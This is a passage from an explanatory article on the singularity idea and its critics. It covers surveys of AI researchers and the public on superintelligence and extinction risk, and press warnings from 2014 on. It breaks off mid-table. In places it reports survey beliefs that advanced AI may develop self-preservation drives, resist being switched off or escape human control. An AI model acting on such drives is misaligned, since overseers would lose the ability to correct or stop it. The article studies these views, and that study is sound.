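Others accepted that superintelligence was possible but thought Kurzweil too optimistic about it. Hibbard (2005), in *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, called the book good but said it had a serious gap. Kurzweil had described the threats from genetic engineering and nanotechnology in detail, along with possible defences, but had not dealt adequately with the threat from AI itself. This criticism is telling because the singularity is supposed to consist of AI. The Extropian philosopher Max More criticised Joy from the optimistic side in *Embrace,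 Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000), accusing him of ignoring everyone who had already thought about these problems and calling relinquishment unrealistic.

Moravec thought the machines would be a higher form of evolution even if they wiped people out, a view that no forecast could prove or disprove. Joy answered "Nah" in the Salon interview. He said that human evolution had long been cultural and that people were free to choose what was in their interest, just as most Western countries had chosen a social safety net that pure competition would not have given them.

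### The rapture of the nerds

Many evangelical Christians believe that Christ will take the faithful up to heaven in the Rapture. The Scottish novelist Ken MacLeod often gets the credit for the phrase "the Rapture for nerds", which he used in *The Cassini Division* (1998). Most people now say "the rapture of the nerds", which Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross took as the title of a comic novel in 2012. A long, friendly New York Times article about Kurzweil prompted the Scientific American blog post *Singularity Schtick*, which used "rapture of the geeks" and called the singularity movement a cult.

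The joke implies that the singularity offers what religions offer, and that people want those things so much that they will believe in them without evidence. By this argument, the singularity's popularity is a sign of wishful thinking, and nobody should take the idea more seriously than any other promise of heaven.

Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies, developed the comparison in the most detail. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) identified three main elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic belief: alienation within the world, desire for a heavenly new world, and the transformation of human beings to live there in purified bodies. He found all three in popular books about robotics and AI. In a later book with the same main title, Geraci (2010) argued that writers such as Moravec and Kurzweil borrow from these traditions, which is a stronger claim than resemblance.

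Kurzweil's predictions most resemble religious belief in their expectation of a coming transformation. He expected a sudden change that would remake the whole world, and he gave a date for it. His hope for immortality is also similar, since he described the body as "version 1.0" and looked forward to a better one. But he expected immortality to come from medicine and engineering, so people can check whether his predictions come true on time, which is harder to do with the promise of heaven.

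The religious idea of an elect, a chosen few who will be saved, fits the singularity less well. In a press report reposted as *promise of rapture for high tech elite* (2011), a critic named Lindvall brought up the Gnostics, an ancient movement whose members, he said, thought that people "save themselves by being smart" and looked down on ordinary Christians. This may describe the manner of some enthusiasts, but Kurzweil expected the technology to become cheap enough for everybody. His future also has no last judgement, since the robots in the bloodstream would work equally well for people who had behaved badly.

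Kurzweil rejected the comparison with religion. At a conference reported in *Ray Kurzweil* (2008), he said the idea of the singularity came from more than thirty years of research on technology trends. He granted that some people were looking for a rapture, and that transcending human limits sounded religious, but he thought one could say the same of technology in general. His own account of his childhood is more ambiguous. His parents sent him to a Unitarian church, where the children studied a different religion every six months. Kurzweil writes that the religion he really grew up with was "veneration for human creativity and the power of ideas".

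Neither side can settle the matter by showing where the idea came from, since a forecast can be true or false whether it began in scripture or in trend research. Preachers warned for centuries that the world might end in fire, and physicists later built weapons that could burn most of its cities, but the resemblance was no reason to doubt that the weapons worked. The comparison with religion also doesn't help in deciding whether Kurzweil's hopes are more likely to come true than the fear that superintelligence will kill everyone. Apocalyptic writings contain both paradise and destruction, so a critic can use them against either prediction.

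The comparison does weaken some evidence. When people have strong reasons to want a belief to be true, the number of believers is weaker evidence that it is. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of Wired who didn't believe in the singularity, said in the 2011 report that it gave scientific, non-religious people the same comfort that heaven gives to others. Such wishes can also affect the dates people predict. Kurzweil would be 97 in 2045, and he had already co-written a health book with the subtitle *Live Long Enough to Live Forever*. That is a reason to check his arithmetic with extra care, but showing that it is wrong would still require finding a mistake.

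Bringsjord and colleagues (2011) called believers in the singularity fideists, people who rest a belief on faith instead of reasons. They wrote that even religious thinkers such as Descartes, Pascal and Leibniz regarded fideism as little more than wishful thinking, and that it had still less place in science and engineering. This charge, if true, is serious whether or not the belief resembles Christianity, but believers can answer it by giving good reasons.

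David Chalmers had tried to do that the year before. He suspected that the subject's speculative flavour had put academics off, which he thought was a shame. The steps of his argument, from AI to AI+ to AI++, don't mention immortality or merging with machines, so someone who finds Kurzweil's hopes embarrassing still has to say which step fails. One possible failure Chalmers discusses is diminishing returns. Suppose the first machine can design a successor 10% better than itself, but the next improvement is only 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. The improvements never stop, but no machine is ever more than about 21% better than the first. Whether real machines would improve like this is an engineering question, and comparing the singularity to religion doesn't help to answer it.

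Geraci seems to have seen the difference. In *Engineering Prophecies* he gives separate reasons for doubting the forecast. He writes that prophetic books have a poor record and that a machine that answers email is very far from a godlike one. He adds that if a machine could answer our email, this might only mean that we had come to expect less from each other.

### The politics of the early audience

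Some of the sharpest criticism of the singularity as a quasi-religious belief came from within the movement. James Hughes, a sociologist, ran the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank for transhumanists, who want to use technology to extend human abilities and lifespans. He called himself a technoprogressive because he shared those aims but wanted governments to make the results safe and distribute them fairly. Hughes (2013), in *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism*, objected mainly to the belief's effect on people's politics. He argued that someone who expects a superintelligence to solve everything soon has little reason to make sacrifices now to reduce poverty or carbon emissions. He associated this attitude with libertarians such as the investor Peter Thiel. He also thought that belief in a coming millennium had led people to overestimate the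 chance of a sudden takeoff, and he expected gradual changes that voters could still influence.

His figures came from a survey of the institute's own audience. According to IEET, more than 400 people responded, and 48% of them called themselves technoprogressives. Almost half of all respondents supported both transhumanism and singularitarianism, at least to some extent. A quarter supported only transhumanism, and a third supported neither.

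Support for singularitarianism varied within the left. Every leftist who was not a transhumanist was indifferent or opposed to it, as were 40% of the technoprogressives, but 58% of the radical left supported it, compared with 45% of everybody else. Hughes suggested that the idea of a sudden break leading to a new society had long appealed to revolutionaries. He may be right, but the 13-point gap is weak evidence for it. If 100 of 400 respondents were radical leftists, the margin of error for the difference would be about 11 points even in a random sample.

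The respondents were self-selected from people who already followed a transhumanist institute. Of the technoprogressives, 91% were male, 91% were white or European, and half had a postgraduate or professional degree. Sixty percent were atheists or agnostics, which is consistent with Kelly's remark about who needed the comfort, but a transhumanist think tank would probably attract such people anyway. The survey does show that people who knew the idea well disagreed about it. Hughes (2017) reported in *What Do Technoprogressives Believe in 2017?* that the technoprogressive share had risen to 54% when the institute repeated the survey, but this may be because different people answered.

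In an article for Zygon, a journal of religion and science, Hughes warned that violence was becoming more likely. Some apocalyptic Christians had begun to include human enhancement in their accounts of the End Times, and all sides were convinced that the fate of humanity was at stake. Hugo de Garis had predicted a war on similar grounds. But many supporters in the 2013 survey did not seem to have such a clear vision of the future. Support for singularitarianism was most closely tied to the belief that new technologies would cause an "abrupt, cataclysmic, worldwide social change by 2050", yet only 52% of supporters agreed with that statement, compared with 31% of other respondents. Hughes admitted that he wasn't sure what the supporters had in mind, or whether they all thought the singularity would be a good thing.

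## Surveys of AI researchers, 2009 to 2026

For a long time, AI researchers mostly left the subject of superintelligence to others. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, convened a panel of leading researchers to discuss the long-term future of AI. They met at Asilomar in California in February 2009. In an interim report that August, they were sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control, and they suggested that scientists explain to outsiders why they felt so comfortable. In 2023, by contrast, 58% of the AI researchers in a survey gave extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, a chance of at least 5%. Researchers may well have grown more worried, but some of the contrast comes from the method, because the panel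 was a discussion among invited people and the survey collected private answers from thousands.

### Early polls and the one-in-three chance

Older polls suggest that researchers never fully agreed. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, cite a poll of 67 computer scientists that the British AI pioneer Donald Michie published in 1973. Of those who answered a question about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs, about half called it negligible and most of the rest called it substantial. At a 2006 conference marking the field's fiftieth anniversary, 41% of 123 voters said machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said it would take more than 50 years. But in 2009, 21 people at a conference on artificial general intelligence (AI with broad, human-like abilities) gave machines an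 even chance of doing Nobel-quality research by 2045.

To get a broader picture, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to four groups in 2012 and 2013. They avoided the word "singularity" because it would associate them with a particular camp. They asked instead about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which they defined as a machine able to do most jobs "at least as well as a typical human", though one expert replied that they couldn't say what a typical human was.

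| Group | Responses | Median year for a 50% chance of HLMI | Average probability of a bad or extremely bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 | 35% |
| Participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 | 36% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 2050 | 19% |
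| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 | 21% |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2040 | 31% |

For the last column, each respondent assumed that HLMI would exist and divided 100% among five long-run results for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. On average they gave 13% to "on balance bad" and 18% to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The total of 31% is an average probability, though people sometimes mistake it for the share of experts who expected a bad result. The average would be the same if every expert had said 31%, or if 31% of them had said 100% and the rest 0%.

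The figure also depends heavily on who answered. The first two groups supplied 115 of the 170 responses, and their members had attended conferences that Müller or both men had organised. The other two groups, mostly people doing technical work, put the chance of a bad result at about 20% on average, which is still high for the long-term goal of their own field.

Respondents thought a sudden singularity was unlikely. Their median estimate of the chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions was 10% within two years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 75% within thirty years. Among the most cited authors, the medians were 5% and 50%.

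Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI research for decades, refused to answer and called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". If many sceptics did the same, the results would overstate experts' confidence that HLMI was coming. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who hadn't replied to check for this, but got only three more answers, too few to tell.

### What 2,778 researchers expected

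The largest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Its lead researcher, Katja Grace, ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, from October 2025, she wrote that the 2024 results were coming soon, but they do not seem to have appeared by early December 2026, so the most recent published figures are from October 2023.

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues contacted about 20,000 researchers who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals. They offered payment and got 2,778 responses, or 15%. Their definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was much stricter than Müller and Bostrom's. It required unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

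"Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI" reports a survey that, like Müller and Bostrom's, asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist and to divide 100% probability among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. In total, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Yet 48% of these optimists, or about a third of all respondents, gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes.

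Each respondent also got one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The answers varied somewhat with the wording:

| What respondents judged | Median probability | Share who gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run outcome (e.g. human extinction), assuming HLMI | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from future AI advances | 5% | 47% |
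| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 41% |
| The same, because humans cannot control advanced AI | 10% | 51% |

Losing control is only one way in which AI could destroy humanity, so the figure in the last row should not be higher than the one in the second. The 4-point difference could be due to chance, given samples of 661 and 1,321, but the median was also higher for the control question in 2022. Respondents may have found the disaster more believable when the question included a cause.

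None of these figures measures only the risk of extinction. Grace concedes that respondents may have imagined other terrible outcomes, such as people surviving with no say in anything, and some mentioned risks other than extinction in their written comments. A headline about a 5% chance of AI killing everyone therefore claims more than the data support.

The question closest to the singularity described an intelligence explosion without using the name. Respondents read an argument that AI systems doing nearly all research would speed up AI progress, and that this feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. But when asked to assume HLMI existed, respondents gave a median chance of 10% that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions two years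 later, and 60% thirty years later. This is close to what Müller and Bostrom found a decade earlier. The typical researcher did not expect an intelligence explosion but thought one plausible. The 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) were still divided about it.

Researchers forecast much earlier dates after ChatGPT's release, but they did not become more pessimistic. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved thirteen years earlier, while the share who gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. That fall is larger than chance would explain, but fewer people finished the 2022 survey, so a difference in who answered may account for part of it. The median probability given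 to extremely bad outcomes has been 5% in every survey since 2016. The median for extremely good outcomes fell from 20% to 10% between 2016 and 2022.

Researchers were asked how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. For false information such as deepfakes, 86% chose "substantial" or "extreme", and 73% did so for dangerous groups using AI to make tools such as engineered viruses. A powerful AI with the wrong goals ranked lower. In the same survey, 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016.

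AI researchers disagreed about how fast AI should progress. In 2023, 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future, and 39% said faster progress would. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This suggests a large shift towards caution, but the questions differ, and someone might want the leading companies to slow down without wanting slower progress in AI as a whole.

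### Why 2047 became 2116

The 2023 survey forecast a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and a 50% chance of "full automation of labor" by 2116, although the two events seem nearly the same. Full automation of labor meant that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions asked respondents to consider what was feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and to ignore jobs where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

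A surgeon's job consists of tasks. If machines could do all of those tasks better and more cheaply, it is hard to see what would keep them from doing the job. HLMI should therefore bring full or nearly full automation. The two dates were also more than sixty years apart in 2016 and 2022, so the 69-year gap is not limited to one year.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason, but they mention some differences between the questions. Respondents were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption only in the HLMI question. Those who expected wars or bans might therefore have given later dates for full automation, though they would need to expect a great deal of disruption to add 69 years. Before the automation question, respondents also had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then think of an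 occupation that would be among the last to be automated and estimate when that would happen. This seems the more promising explanation. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate has a specific obstacle in mind, whereas "every task" is abstract enough to pass over quickly. People may also think of an occupation as more than the sum of its tasks.

Smaller changes in the questions also affected the forecasts. Half of the respondents gave the year by which high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would reach a given probability, and half gave its probability by a given year. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years, and the second group's implied the same chance within 34 years.

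The published dates also depend on how researchers combine the answers. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and read off the year in which the average reached 50%. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement calls. Such choices can move the date by decades. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median year for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2040, but the mean was 2081, because a few respondents gave dates centuries away.

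Another result in the 2023 survey supports the earlier date. Respondents estimated how much of the way to human-level performance their own area of AI had come since they started working in it. Extending that pace gives a median of 19 years to reach that level, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for full automation.

Both dates are uncertain. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that experts have no track record on this question, and that forecasters have tended to place human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead regardless of when they were asked. The AI Impacts series doesn't fit that pattern well, since the expected wait for HLMI fell from about 45 years in 2016 to 24 in 2023. But some of its shorter forecasts now look wrong. Respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about twenty years before it could produce publishable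 mathematical theorems. AI has since solved famous open problems in mathematics, and an article from October 2026 is titled *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*

### Dietterich's objection and Grace's reply

In January 2024 newspapers reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Several researchers objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, had declined an invitation to take part after reading the questions. He complained that many of them were written from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that HLMI would exist, which not every researcher accepts, and he thought almost any answer to those questions could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, had taken part and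 regretted it because the questions never specified how AI would cause extinction. Other critics pointed out that some of AI Impacts' money came from backers of effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible and has campaigned about AI risk.

Grace's reply, which doesn't name Dietterich, deals mostly with whether worried people were more likely to answer. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress". About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, as Dietterich did, and 95% of those who answered at least one reached the end. Her best evidence comes from respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and who were therefore unlikely to have joined the survey to raise an alarm about them. Their median probability for extinction or similar disempowerment was also 5%.

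An audience of worried people gave very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on people who chose to attend a Harvard event on the subject and answered a slightly reworded version of the AI Impacts question. Before the event, their median answer was between 40% and 60%.

Grace's evidence is weaker on the 85% who never took part. Researchers who think all such forecasting is silly could have guessed the topic from the invitation and deleted it. In 2024 AI Impacts asked non-respondents for their reasons, and only twelve gave any. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist at the company Hugging Face, suspected that busy senior people would ignore the email, as she had. She also objected that the survey's list of conferences left out the main ones on AI ethics. Seniority made little difference to respondents' answers about extremely bad outcomes,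 which addresses her concern about senior people but not the one about conferences.

Dietterich is right that one of the main questions assumes HLMI will exist. Someone who gives a 10% chance of catastrophe if HLMI exists, and a 50% chance that it ever will, gives that catastrophe only a 5% chance overall. But the three questions about extinction did not contain this assumption, and the answers to them were slightly more alarming, so the assumption can't have produced the high figures.

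A subtler form of his objection, which is harder to answer, is that simply asking for the probability of extinction suggests that it is worth taking seriously, and that people unused to small probabilities may write 5% when they mean "hardly any". Grace discusses an experiment in which members of the public gave estimates almost a million times lower when they saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". She replies that somebody who means one in a million would round to 0% or 1%, and that many respondents gave well over 10%, which is hard to explain as rounding. The 5% is therefore unlikely to be mere confusion, though her reply doesn't show that anyone worked it out.

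Dietterich doubts that most respondents performed a careful risk analysis, and Grace doesn't claim that they did. She calls the forecasts rough estimates and says they matter because people used to assert that nobody who worked in AI worried about it destroying humanity. Rough estimates are enough to refute that assertion, but not to decide how much a government should spend on preventing the disaster. For that decision, Dietterich's demand for research on each specific risk seems right.

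### Why experts disagree with one another

Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with machine learning experience, about 10% of those he had emailed, for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe.) Their beliefs fell into two clusters. People in the first see AI as a controllable tool and tend to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a misbehaving system, and that others overstate catastrophic risk. People in the second see advanced AI as an agent that will develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

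The respondents were closely divided on some of these beliefs. Fifty-one percent expected self-preservation drives to emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, and 35% thought we could always turn the machines off. Forty-three percent thought that people generally overstate catastrophic risks, but 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth held both views.

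Field suggests that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with research on AI safety. Only 21% of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. It refers to the prediction that AIs with very different goals will pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. People who knew the term were less likely to think that others overstate the risks, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Worry may also lead to familiarity, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. And Field recruited most of his safety researchers through a fellowship on AI safety, so they would know the vocabulary and share the concern whether or not one caused the other.

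He also ran a small experiment that counts against his explanation. Respondents read one of four texts: a warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a dramatic forecast by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, an excerpt from Bill Joy's essay of 2000, or an ordinary news article for comparison. Their opinions hardly shifted. A few minutes of reading may be too little to change anyone's mind, and only 87 people got as far as the experiment. But if the sceptics had just never heard the arguments, one would expect reading them to have more effect.

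### The gap between experts and the public

A 2025 Pew Research Center report compared more than 5,000 American adults with more than 1,000 AI experts living in the United States. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of the public. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) also found practitioners more favourable than the public, but both groups were less favourable than in Pew's survey. Asked about the impact of AI on society over roughly the next ten years, 33% of practitioners in universities and industry were favourable, compared with 10% of the public, while 51% of practitioners expected a negative effect.

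The lower figures don't show that opinion became more negative. In 2025 Loakman and Lin surveyed 76 practitioners and 212 other people, most of them European, whom they recruited through university email lists, social media and a survey-exchange website. They criticise Pew for using a standing panel, but Pew recruits its panel at random, which makes its figure for the public much better than theirs. Both studies asked about AI in general, so neither shows how far experts and the public differ on superintelligence.

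Experts' greater knowledge is the simplest explanation for the gap, but knowledge doesn't reliably make people optimistic. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 55% of researchers said that misunderstandings of AI research explained people's concerns about future AI risks almost entirely or to a large extent. But AI Impacts also found that researchers who had thought more about AI risks gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. In Loakman and Lin's survey, members of the public who worked in other areas of technology answered much like everyone else, so general familiarity with computers doesn't seem to explain the gap either.

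Self-interest could explain some of AI practitioners' optimism. They often earn good salaries from the technology, while many other people worry that it will take their jobs. Loakman and Lin found that 31% of practitioners, but only 4% of the public, would let companies train AI on publicly available material without explicit consent, which would make practitioners' work easier. Even if practitioners are sincere and pay doesn't affect their judgement, a field will contain more than its share of optimists, because people who think a technology will do harm are less likely to spend their careers on it. Some pessimists do stay, and Loakman and Lin suggest they may do so to steer the work in a better direction.

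The size of the gap also depends on whom the pollster calls an expert. Pew and AI Impacts mostly counted people who publish on AI, and only about one in ten of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 were women. Safety specialists are far more worried. Field's survey asked people how far they agreed, on a five-point scale, that catastrophic risks are overstated. Safety specialists averaged 1.6, against 3.3 for academics and 3.6 for people in industry, though there were only about ten safety specialists. In 2026 individual safety researchers publicly estimated the risk of extinction at anywhere from just over 10% to 70%, on various assumptions. People with a proven record of forecasting are the least worried. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which 88 "superforecasters", chosen for their accuracy on other questions, put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%,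 while the AI experts in the same study put it at 3%. The superforecasters had shown that they could predict events a year or two ahead, and the AI experts knew the technology, but neither group's forecasts of human extinction could be checked against past results.

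## 2014 to 2021: warnings in the press and the first polls of the public

Superintelligence became a regular news topic in 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a book about it and Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk warned that AI might end the human race. Many AI researchers thought the alarm was premature. Pollsters began asking the public about thinking machines in general, then in 2018 about machines that could outperform people at almost every task.

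### Bostrom, Hawking and Musk

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* became a New York Times best-seller, which is unusual for a dense work of philosophy. Its main ideas were familiar to readers of the Extropian mailing list, which Bostrom had joined in 1996. Khatchadourian (2015), in a New Yorker profile titled *The Doomsday Invention*, credits him with bringing the rigour of analytic philosophy to ideas from the margins of academia. Bostrom compared people facing an intelligence explosion to "small children playing with a bomb", though he did not claim that one was near. He also thought that a properly controlled superintelligence could give humanity a magnificent future.

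Hawking had raised the subject before the book came out, in a May 2014 article in The Independent titled *Stephen Hawking*. He and three other scientists (Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek) explained Good's intelligence explosion and Vinge's "singularity" to newspaper readers. They wrote that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. They complained that hardly anyone was preparing for it, and wrote that if aliens told us they would arrive in a few decades, we would not just reply "OK, call us when you get here".

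That December an interviewer asked Hawking about the new software he used to speak, and he answered that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". The BBC ran the story under the headline *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*. The article also quoted chatbot creator Rollo Carpenter, who expected people to stay in charge of the technology for a decent length of time. In May, Hawking and his co-authors had called AI potentially the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity, but the December headline included only the danger.

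Musk, who ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In October 2014 he told students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat. He said he was increasingly inclined to favour national or even international regulation, then compared AI developers to the man in stories who is sure he can control the demon he summons. CSER, a Cambridge research centre that he advised, quotes the passage at length in *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI*. The headline of Kedmey (2014), *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*, mentions the demon but not his remark about regulation.

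By the end of the year, the book and the two men's comments had the media "buzzing", according to the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014). Musk also gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit Tegmark had co-founded, for research on keeping AI beneficial. The institute's *From the New Yorker* (2015) credits a conference in Puerto Rico that January with helping to launch the research programme. Some AI researchers had come to agree that safety work should begin long before advanced AI exists.

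### How AI researchers answered

Khatchadourian noticed that the people who said AI was not a problem tended to work in AI. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex". Another leading researcher said he didn't worry about AI for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars.

*Philosophy in the Face of Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer, 2016) describes how researchers reacted when Bostrom spoke at a major AI conference in Phoenix that year. Some complained on social media that the invitation gave him credibility he didn't deserve. Etzioni got a laugh by pointing out that the talk had no data, though he granted that the subject hardly allowed any. Thomas Dietterich doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen and asked what experiment could test the idea. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi said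 it was as if people had responded to the discovery of DNA's structure by listing the ways to abuse it.

Conitzer, an AI researcher, explains this coolness by the field's history. Early researchers had promised far too much and lost both funding and respect, so their successors learned to avoid anything that looked like hype. If he is right, researchers would have avoided the subject whether or not the danger was real, so their silence is poor evidence that there was no danger. He adds that most researchers had also dismissed the work that led to deep learning until it started to produce impressive results.

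In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence sent 193 of its fellows a single question on Etzioni's behalf. The question, reproduced in AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we" would achieve it. Of the 80 who replied, none expected it within 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. Etzioni concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity.

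In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, published in MIT Technology Review, the political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell objected that Etzioni had not asked whether superintelligence was a threat. They were clearly right about this, because predicting when superintelligence will arrive is different from judging whether it would be good or bad. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" himself, and he was plainly worried. Dafoe and Russell also pointed out that the same figures would support the headline that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable. Etzioni replied that claims about the risk still needed data, but agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He also apologised for quoting an anonymous researcher who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump.

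The two sides often disagreed less than the headlines suggested. *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), written by a panel of 17 experts that included Etzioni, Stone and Brooks, found no cause for concern that AI was an "imminent" threat to humankind. Bostrom could have agreed with that finding.

### Thirty years of The New York Times

Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, examined more than 3 million New York Times articles published between January 1986 and mid-2016 to find out how the tone of the news had changed. They kept every paragraph containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", a little over 8,000. Three paid online workers read each paragraph. They rated its relevance to AI and its optimism or pessimism about AI's future, each on a five-point scale, and ticked any specific hopes and fears it expressed.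 Fast and Horvitz then grouped the paragraphs back into articles and counted the articles by year.

Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period, but the share of AI articles that mentioned people losing control of AI more than tripled between the 1980s and the 2010s. The workers also marked hopes and fears about the singularity itself, though the clear trends that Fast and Horvitz describe concern other topics.

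The finding about loss of control rests on only 231 mentions in thirty years, so the share for the 1980s must come from a handful of articles. Because such labels were rare, Fast and Horvitz counted a fear as present if one of the three workers marked it. When they checked this rule on military uses of AI, about one label in five was wrong. Requiring two votes removed the errors but missed 41% of the real cases. A steady error rate would not create a rising trend, but the errors make the exact size of the increase doubtful.

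Coverage of AI rose sharply in late 2009, almost five years before Bostrom's book, so interest was already growing when Bostrom, Hawking and Musk gave their warnings. Fast and Horvitz don't know why coverage rose, but they mention advances in deep learning and a front-page story about the Asilomar meeting, which grew out of a panel Horvitz had convened.

Fast and Horvitz treat the newspaper as a stand-in for public opinion. To test this, they trained a program on the workers' labels and ran it on posts about AI from 2010 to 2015 on the discussion website Reddit. Worry about losing control rose in a similar way there. But Reddit's users may have been discussing the same news, and they are not a representative sample of the public. A telephone poll from the period had very different results.

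### Asking Americans directly

Between March 30 and April 2, 2015, Monmouth University interviewed a random sample of 1,005 American adults. Interviewers described AI as computers "being able to think for themselves" and asked how it would affect society if scientists managed to develop it. Only 11% expected more good than harm, 42% expected more harm than good, and 43% expected about equal amounts. The public was therefore much more pessimistic than The New York Times, at least on this wording, which suggests something closer to human-level AI than to the voice assistants of 2015.

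Hawking's and Musk's warnings don't seem to explain the pessimism, because 39% had already expected more harm when another polling firm asked the same question in 1987. The share expecting more good changed more, falling from 20% in 1987 to 11% in 2015. In 2015, 44% were also at least somewhat worried that AI could threaten the existence of the human race. News coverage doesn't seem to have caused this worry, since people who had heard a lot about recent developments in AI were about as likely to be worried (44%) as people who had heard nothing (47%).

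Two years later the Future of Life Institute asked people outright whether they wanted superintelligence. Tegmark (2017), in *Superintelligence survey*, presented the answers of the first 14,866 people to complete the online questionnaire accompanying his book *Life 3.0*. He also asked who should be in control if superintelligence arrives, and which of twelve imagined futures people preferred. The respondents were self-selected from people who had come across Tegmark's book or the institute's website, and later visitors could see earlier answers before giving their own. The margin of error for a random sample of that size, about 0.8 percentage points, therefore doesn't apply.

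Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, came much closer to measuring public opinion. Dafoe had earlier argued with Etzioni, and his research centre was part of Bostrom's institute at Oxford, so the survey's questions deserve a close look. He and Baobao Zhang published them in full and had registered their plan of analysis in advance. The polling company YouGov interviewed 2,387 Americans online in June 2018, then selected 2,000 who matched the adult population in age, sex, race and education. This was not a probability sample, but it was far better than an open questionnaire.

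Zhang and Dafoe defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as machines that can perform almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human at each. They asked people to suppose that HLMI could be developed one day and to say what its overall impact on humanity would be in the long run:

| Expected impact | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Extremely good | 5% |
| On balance good | 21% |
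| More or less neutral | 21% |
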